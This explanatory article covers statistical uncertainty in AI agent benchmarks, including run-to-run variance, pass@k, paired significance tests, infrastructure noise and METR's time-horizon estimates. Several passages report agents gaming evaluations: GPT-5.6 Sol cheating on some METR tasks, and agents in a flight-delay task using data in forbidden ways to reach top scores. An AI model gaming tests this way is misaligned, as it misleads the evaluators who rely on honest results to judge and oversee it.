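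Even at temperature 0, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks.

### Sixty thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified

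In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from GitHub, with tests that check each repair. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds and ran every pair at its usual temperature and at temperature 0, giving twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories, the full records of what an agent wrote and what its tools returned.

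All three models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. One scaffold, nano-agent, was the researchers' own minimal design, and the other was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

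| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Each configuration's best and worst scores across ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A single run of Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at its usual temperature could have scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation is a better guide than this range, which tends to grow with the number of runs. Scores also vary more between runs on smaller benchmarks. For an agent as inconsistent as A, the standard deviation between runs would be 1.4 points on 500 tasks and 3.2 points on 100.

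Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, but ten runs are too few to establish that temperature 0 makes scores noisier. The change in DeepSWE-preview's mean score with nano-agent is much clearer. It fell by 11 points, so an evaluator who set the temperature to 0 to get more precise scores would have badly underestimated the model as people normally use it.

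Bjarnason and colleagues also identified the first token where two runs on the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median was the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. Each token depends on the text before it, so an early difference can change which file the agent opens and what it tries next.

In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to add a method to a part of the Django web framework that splits long lists into pages. Their first 93 tokens were identical, but one run then continued with a phrase about searching for the relevant class and the other with a phrase about checking the source code. The first run went straight to one file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

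The example shows how a tiny difference can decide an outcome, but not how often that happens. Runs nearly always diverged early, yet many still ended in the same result. The researchers expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, which is plausible, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths.

They also calculated how many runs an evaluator needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about

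runs = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

The 2.8 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of one point takes 36 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, a gain of two points takes 9, and a gain of ten points takes one. These figures apply to benchmark accuracy on the same 500 tasks, not to generalized accuracy.

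### Variation in frontier models

The strongest current models also vary from run to run. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran each of its models five times on about 100 expert-written programming tasks, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The 95% margins for variation between runs were 1.9 and 1.5 points. These margins apply to averages of five runs, so scores from single runs of either model would have a standard deviation of roughly two points. The margins for the choice of tasks were much wider, at 4.7 and 5.5 points.

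*EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on web applications whose requirements keep changing, ran each of its Anthropic and OpenAI models three times. The grades of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied by about 0.025 between runs, so the 0.001 gap between them does not show that either model is better. Claude Fable 5's grades varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.004, though three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation.

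A stronger model may be more consistent on a given task. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents repeatedly analyzed the same artificial financial data and reached a yes-or-no conclusion. Two runs of the same model disagreed 12% of the time for the model labeled Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. All three runs of Qwen3-32B, which Bjarnason's experiment also used, agreed on only 45% of the datasets with no real effect and 15% of those with a weak one. The exact figures from Bjarnason's experiment therefore shouldn't be applied to frontier models, but single runs of those models should still be treated with caution.

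An agent's overall score can also stay steady across runs while its results on individual test cases vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the open-weight model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, partly because gains on some cases offset losses on others. A user with one of those 16 cases would have found the agent much less predictable than its overall score suggests.

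### At least one success, or success every time

Two measures describe what happens when an agent gets several attempts. **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and **pass^k** is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of m recorded runs on a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

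Suppose agent A repairs one bug in 6 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs. Only four runs failed, so every choice includes at least one success, and the estimated pass@5 is 100%. Only six of the choices contain five successes, so the estimated pass^5 is 6/252, or 2.4%. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 60% would have a pass@5 of 99.0% and a pass^5 of 7.8%.

Across all 100 bugs, A has a pass@5 of 81% and a pass^5 of 43%, because it always repairs 42 bugs and never repairs 18. An agent that repaired every bug 62% of the time would have the same ordinary score, but a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of only 9%.

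Real agents differ in this way too. On *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which has 70 tasks in building web interfaces, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 55.7% of its runs and Kimi K3 in 56.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on 40% of the tasks, and Kimi K3 on 20%. But Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 86% of the tasks, compared with 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did on 36. But Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus.

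The gap was also large for the open-weight models. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent solved 63.5% on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

The right measure depends on who deals with the failures. pass@k suits uses where someone can easily recognize a success and discard the rest, as when a program checks mathematical proofs. It also suits safety tests of whether an attacker with many attempts could succeed once. But if the checking is unreliable, extra attempts also make it more likely that a wrong answer will be accepted.

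pass^k suits an agent that handles the same kind of request again and again with nobody checking, such as one that approves refunds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust. It also separates consistent outcomes from consistent methods and consistent costs, since an agent can succeed every time by a different route and at a different price. For the firm, which gives each bug to an agent once and hands the failures to an engineer, the ordinary success rate is the relevant one.

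Evaluators should also state what they count as a pass. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SaaS-Bench* that three attempts raised pass@k by about 8 points over one attempt for four models working in business software. Their pass@k is the average of the best partial scores. The models completed fewer than 4% of the tasks from start to finish, so this score is far from the share of tasks solved.

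### Is agent A better than agent B?

A solved 62 of the firm's bugs and B solved 58. If the firm had only these two totals, it would combine the separate standard errors:

SE(unpaired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ) = √( 4.85² + 4.94² ) = 6.9 points

But both agents attempted the same bugs, so the firm can subtract B's result from A's on each one. The difference is +1 on the 14 bugs that only A solved, −1 on the 10 that only B solved, and 0 on the other 76. The mean difference is 0.04 and the variance is 24/100 − 0.04² = 0.238, which gives

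SE(paired) = √( 0.238 / 100 ) = 4.9 points

Pairing helps because bugs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Their results have a correlation of 0.5, and subtracting one from the other on each bug removes the shared difficulty. Miller notes that this reduces variance without extra runs, and recommends that developers publish paired differences with their standard errors.

The 95% interval for A's lead is 4 ± 9.6 points, or roughly −6 to +14. The data are compatible with both a small advantage for B and a large one for A, so they do not show which agent is better or that the two are equally good.

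McNemar's test (1947) leads to the same conclusion using only the 24 bugs on which the agents differed. If neither agent were better, each agent would be equally likely to win each of these bugs, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur 54% of the time. A would have needed to win at least 18 of the 24 for the result to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 5% of the time.

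Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap, as people often do, can miss a real difference between the systems. Suppose B had solved 54 bugs, all of them among A's 62. The intervals would run from about 52% to 72% for A and from 44% to 64% for B, but A would have won all eight bugs on which the agents differed. If each agent were equally likely to win each of those bugs, one of them would win all eight less than 1% of the time. So although Messing found overlapping intervals for all 16 pairs of neighbors on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a paired test might still find differences. Such a test needs the results for each task, which a table of total scores does not contain.

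Whether a lead is significant can also depend on whether the comparison is meant to cover only the tasks tested or similar tasks too. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. Combining the two systems' run-to-run margins gives a margin of about 2.4 points, so Opus is probably better on those particular tasks. But combining their margins for the choice of tasks gives about 7.2 points, so the lead could easily disappear on another set. A paired analysis of the individual tasks might narrow that second margin.

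### How many tasks a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can calculate how large it has to be. Miller gives the number of independent questions as

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A² / K_A + σ_B² / K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance across questions of the gap between the two systems' true success rates. For each system, σ_A² or σ_B² is the average variance between answers to the same question, and K_A or K_B is the number of answers per question. For a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ), the first bracket is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

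In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and answers don't vary between runs. Detecting a difference of three points takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 970 questions, so he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Evaluating agents takes more questions because their answers vary. If each system's answer variance is 1/6, as it is when question difficulty is uniformly distributed, detecting the same difference takes almost 3,900 questions with one run per question, or about 1,260 with ten.

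The firm's test was far too small. The paired variance of 0.238 already includes the noise from single runs, so reliably detecting a four-point lead would take 7.85 × 0.238 / 0.04², or about 1,170 bugs. With 100 bugs, the smallest lead the test could reliably detect is almost 14 points. If A's true lead is four points, a test this small has only about a 13% chance of producing a significant result, and any significant lead it found for A would be at least 9.6 points, more than twice the true lead.

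Repeated runs can compensate only when the evaluator cares about a fixed set of tasks, perhaps a single one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents one task, improving a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each result by the chance that the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of the six combinations of three scaffolds and two open-weight models 52 times.

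The averages of the six combinations spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same combination. When the researchers compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Even for the widest gaps observed, telling two scaffolds apart on the same model would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. One task can't represent coding in general, but the result suggests that three trials of each product are too few for a team choosing between two.

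### Many models and many tries

A leaderboard of nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine were equally good and the 36 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The real chance is lower because the tests share models, but it is still well above 5%.

Holm's method controls this risk. The evaluator sorts the 36 p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. The smallest must be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on, and the evaluator stops at the first failure. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied the method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Each of the three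 would have been significant if tested alone with the unpaired formula.

Chandrahas had only total scores, so he could not use paired tests, which might have confirmed some of those gaps. The correction for multiple comparisons matters when someone scans the whole table and reports the differences that stand out, but a buyer who compares only two models chosen in advance doesn't need it.

Reporting the best of many tries biases the score upward. The highest of ten results from a bell-shaped distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With the 1.5-point standard deviation typical of Bjarnason's experiment, a developer who ran the same agent ten times and published the best score would gain an average of 2.3 points without improving the agent. The same happens when a developer tries ten equally good prompts and reports the highest score. Testing the chosen version again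 on new tasks removes this bias.

Taking the best attempt on each task separately inflates the score much more. Across the nine configurations in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), the average score was 34.8, but it rose to 53.7 when only the best of three attempts on each task counted. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, counting only the best of five attempts raises Claude Fable 5.1 from 46.5% to 66.7%. GPT-6 Astra's ordinary score is 63.7%, so a table that mixed the two kinds of score would wrongly rank Claude Fable 5.1 above it.

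Picking the best attempt is still a sensible way to use an agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts that obeyed the task's rules raised the typical result by 0.0081, almost as much as the whole spread between their six combinations. The rule check was essential because ten of the 312 runs used data in forbidden ways, including the seven with the highest scores.

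### Memory limits, timeouts and other effects of the test machines

The computers that run a test can also change its result. An agent usually works in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. The difference was statistically significant.

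Loosening the limits to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts. The success rate did not change significantly, since most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. When the limits were loosened further, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now use methods that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

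In one task that required fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a standard set of data-science tools and ran out of memory before writing any code for the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves with the basic tools already available. A tight memory limit favors the second approach, so changing the limit can alter the models' ranking as well as their scores. More runs under the same limit would not reveal this bias.

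The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction on several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly and agents hit time limits, but they did not measure this formally.

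They recommend giving each container a guaranteed allowance of resources and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops it. The gap between the two should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes without noticeably raising the score. The Terminal-Bench team adopted this approach for version 4.0, recalibrating time, processor and memory limits, and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

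Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three points until the test configurations are documented and matched. Even with matched configurations, some larger gaps would be unconvincing. If success rates varied across Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks as much as agent A's vary across bugs, the choice of tasks alone would give each score a standard error of about four points.

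## Uncertainty in a fitted measure: METR's time horizon

Agent A's 62% is a plain average, and anyone who has the 100 results can recompute it. Other headline numbers in AI evaluation come from a statistical model fitted to the results, so they also depend on that model's design. The best-known example is the 50% time horizon, which METR researchers proposed in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's estimates rose from a few seconds at most for GPT-2 (2019) to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026).

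METR uses human time only as a measure of task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and METR leaves their speed out of the calculation.

### How METR computes a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. It combines 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer ones from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Software scores every attempt as a pass or a failure.

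To measure how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and times them, typically with about four attempts per task. It then calculates the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Times of one, two and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours, while their ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid timing, so METR uses an expert's value for them. Timings are missing most often for long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more have measured times.

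Each agent attempts each task six to eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance p that the agent passes a task of human length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Software picks the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

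p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The bracketed term is 1/4 for an 80% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

The 80% horizon is thus not a separate measurement. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, explains in a note for METR that a two-parameter curve cannot fit its top and bottom independently, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. He thinks a 99% horizon is out of reach because it would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

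METR also adjusts for task families, because an agent that passes one task in a family is likely to pass the others. Each task gets a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### What the published interval covers

METR computes its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within families, then attempts within tasks, and refits the curve to each sample. In January 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. The upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate, compared with 4.4 times for the same model on an older version of the suite, which had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

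The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wider still, from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks that a model can solve and tasks it can't to estimate its time horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results could rule out a short horizon but not a very long one. Lee quotes METR's David Rein warning that the estimate was extremely noisy.

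In March 2026, Alexander Barry analyzed the sources of this uncertainty for METR. He considers the choice of tasks the most important, often changing the horizon by a factor of two in either direction. With so few tasks at each length, a horizon depends heavily on which kinds of task are common there. The bootstrap captures only part of this uncertainty because it resamples the tasks METR already has, so no sample can contain a 40-hour task or a kind of work that is missing from the suite.

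The interval leaves out uncertainty about anything that stays the same in every bootstrap sample. The curve is always logistic, METR treats each task's human length as exactly known, and decisions about what counts as a pass do not change. Barry estimated the size of several of these omissions, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the end of the suite.

### How passing more easy tasks can lower a horizon

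Barry made an altered copy of Opus 4.6's results in which the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The reason is that the curve has to account for easy and hard tasks with the same slope. Suppose a model passes 66% of its attempts at four-hour tasks, and compare two curves that both go through that point:

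| Slope | Chance of failing a one-minute task | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 1.6 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 0.6 | 1.9% | 1.2 hours | 12.1 hours |

Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. Each failure is about three times as probable under the flatter curve, so the fit shifts towards it. The flatter curve also falls more slowly beyond four hours, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. A few failures on one-minute tasks can therefore add hours to the horizon.

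Results on very long tasks would normally prevent this, because a curve that is too flat predicts successes on them that don't happen. But the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. Among the models Barry checked, the change substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6.

A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until March 3, 2026, the fitting procedure included regularization, a penalty often used to keep a model from fitting noise. The penalty grew with the square of the slope, so it made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and raised the 80% horizons of all models.

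Barry also tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and others estimated the shape of the curve from the data. Reasonable methods gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. He tested each method by fitting it with one family left out at a time and comparing its predictions with the results on that family. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best. His figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours, well below the headline value of 12 but inside the published interval.

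### Five public tasks and many uncertain times

About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. A model could have seen public tasks during training, so Barry recalculated the horizons without them. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its problems, Opus 4.5 had passed 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The problems involve optimizing something, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this. Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If he is right, the interval already covers this uncertainty.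 If the model had seen the answers, the 12-hour figure would be biased, and the bootstrap would not detect it.

Barry is least certain about the human times. Comparing repeated timings of the same tasks, he estimated that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true length. For lengths that experts estimated, the factor is 4. A task that takes most people 8 hours might be listed as 16 hours because the one person who finished it was slow, and any model that solves it then gets credit for 16 hours. The longest listed lengths are the most likely to be exaggerated in this way, which pushes up the horizons of the strongest models.

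Nobody can remove the noise from the task lengths, so Barry added artificial noise to them, measured how the horizon of Opus 4.6 changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. This gave an estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes with the public tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes without them, close to the bottom of the published interval. The method is rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

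| Source | Typical size for recent models | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | 50% horizon up to 35% lower, 80% horizon up to 100% higher | No |
| Leaving out public tasks | 50% horizon usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Only as ordinary variation between tasks |
| Noise in human times | 50% horizon perhaps 30% lower (0% to 60%), 80% horizon perhaps 20% higher (0% to 50%) | No |
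| Regularization mistake | 50% horizon up to 20% too high | No, but METR has corrected it |

Most of these alternatives lower the 50% horizon of the best models, which suggests that the headline values were somewhat too high. Other choices raise it. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took these failures into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The same reanalysis found that including the uncertainty of the human times widens the intervals by 14%. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonym, and an AI wrote nearly all of the code for the reanalysis.

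The time horizon also depends on whom METR timed. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa concedes that engineers at AI companies would be faster and that conventions such as whom to time could change a horizon by more than a quarter, but he thinks applying them consistently matters more. The error may be larger than he suggests. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

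### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

By the middle of 2026, the task suite could no longer reliably measure the strongest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, has carried a warning since May 8 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the page at the same time.

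In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model had cheated on some tasks, for which the curve needs either a pass, a failure or no result at all. The choice made an enormous difference:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
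| Successes | More than 270 hours | |

Counting cheating as failure gives the horizon for legitimate solutions, but the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids that problem but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is extrapolated from tasks that all take less than 30 hours. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged the model's capabilities from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

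The bootstrap resamples attempts after METR has scored them, so the interval of 5 to 40 hours cannot reflect disagreement about the scoring. The interval looks no worse than the one for Opus 4.6, and a reader who saw only the standard result could easily take it for a usable measurement.

METR has since changed the suite again. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents new evidence on public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgment. In one such task, the models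 had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Longer tasks should make it possible again to test the strongest models on tasks both shorter and longer than their time horizons. They also worsen two existing problems, because paying several people to finish a task that lasts weeks is expensive, and open-ended work needs a person or a model to judge it.

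### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

Some two-hour tasks are harder than others, but the logistic curve treats them all as equally difficult. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt at a failed task is therefore less likely to succeed than the average rate suggests, as with agent A's bugs.

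Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found the same pattern across all 26 models in METR's public data. When one model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent, as METR's curve assumes.

They therefore gave each task its own difficulty, which depends on its human time, its family and factors specific to that task. They also allowed the relation between time and difficulty to curve, whereas METR's method requires a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The fitted relation is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task in the suite is barely harder for an AI model than a typical 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from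 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

When Nguyen and Fithian tested their statistical models on families left out of the fitting, the models predicted better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. Barry had guessed that more complex statistical models of this kind were relatively unlikely to move horizons that far. The bent and straight versions are nearly the same for the strongest AI models, so the criticism affects the interpretation of estimates from the GPT-4 era more than the latest ones.

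Unexpectedly, the reanalysis also supports METR. The new model estimates each AI's ability without reference to human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the new model's own horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to rank AIs well by ability on software tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

Evaluators have to recheck the link between human time and difficulty for each new set of tasks. METR found only a weak correlation when it applied the method to questions about videos. For visual computer use, Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly linear relation should hold for tasks longer than those in the 228-task suite. If difficulty stopped rising with length beyond 30 hours, a small real improvement could add hundreds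 of hours to a model's horizon.

### The level of a horizon and the trend

Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He still stands by the paper's main result, the rate at which horizons grow. These positions are compatible because if METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but their doubling time would stay the same.

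An error that affects only the long tasks does change the trend, and the effect is larger over shorter periods. Between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled roughly 13 to 15 times. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two, one of those doublings would be false, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer. But from GPT-4o, at 5 minutes, to Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, horizons doubled only six times, so removing one doubling would make the doubling time 20% longer. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with this concern. Since most of the long tasks have no measured times, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

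ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, but did not test whether METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. If it did, the times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and real growth would be faster than METR's chart shows.

The choice of tasks and starting date has a larger effect. METR compared doubling times on its first suite and on Time Horizon 1.1, with 95% intervals for one of the periods:

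| Models released | First suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the second row, the new suite shortened the doubling time by a fifth. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. All these figures predate the correction of the regularization mistake, but a 20% cut to the latest horizons is only a third of a doubling.

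In both columns, growth seems to be speeding up, but this is disputed. Jonas Moss (2026), in a critique cited by Nguyen and Fithian, claims that METR's data cannot distinguish between different trajectories. METR replies that it compared several curves on the models released up to March 2025, and that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. That comparison rules out some extreme alternatives, but it does not settle whether the doubling time shortened after 2023, because the evidence for that depends on recent models, whose horizons are the least certain. Lee likewise says that the apparent jump with Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, might be real or a statistical artifact.

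The evidence for sustained exponential growth on this kind of software task is strong, because horizons have grown by a factor of more than 10,000, far more than any of the known errors could explain. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth. A single model's measured horizon is accurate to within about a factor of two if it is well inside the suite's range of task lengths. For the strongest models of 2026, the 228-task suite gives little more than a lower bound. Differences between neighboring models are somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest, because both models attempted the same tasks. Even so, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

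Forecasts depend on both the current time horizon and how fast it doubles. Kwa and his colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), which is 3.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Counting from February 2026, the horizon would reach one month around January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, around June 2027 if every 131 days, and around February 2028 if every 196 days. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only six hours, each date would be one doubling time later, or three to six months. Using the slowest trend instead of the fastest delays the date by more than a year.

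## Faulty tasks, faulty grading and shortcuts

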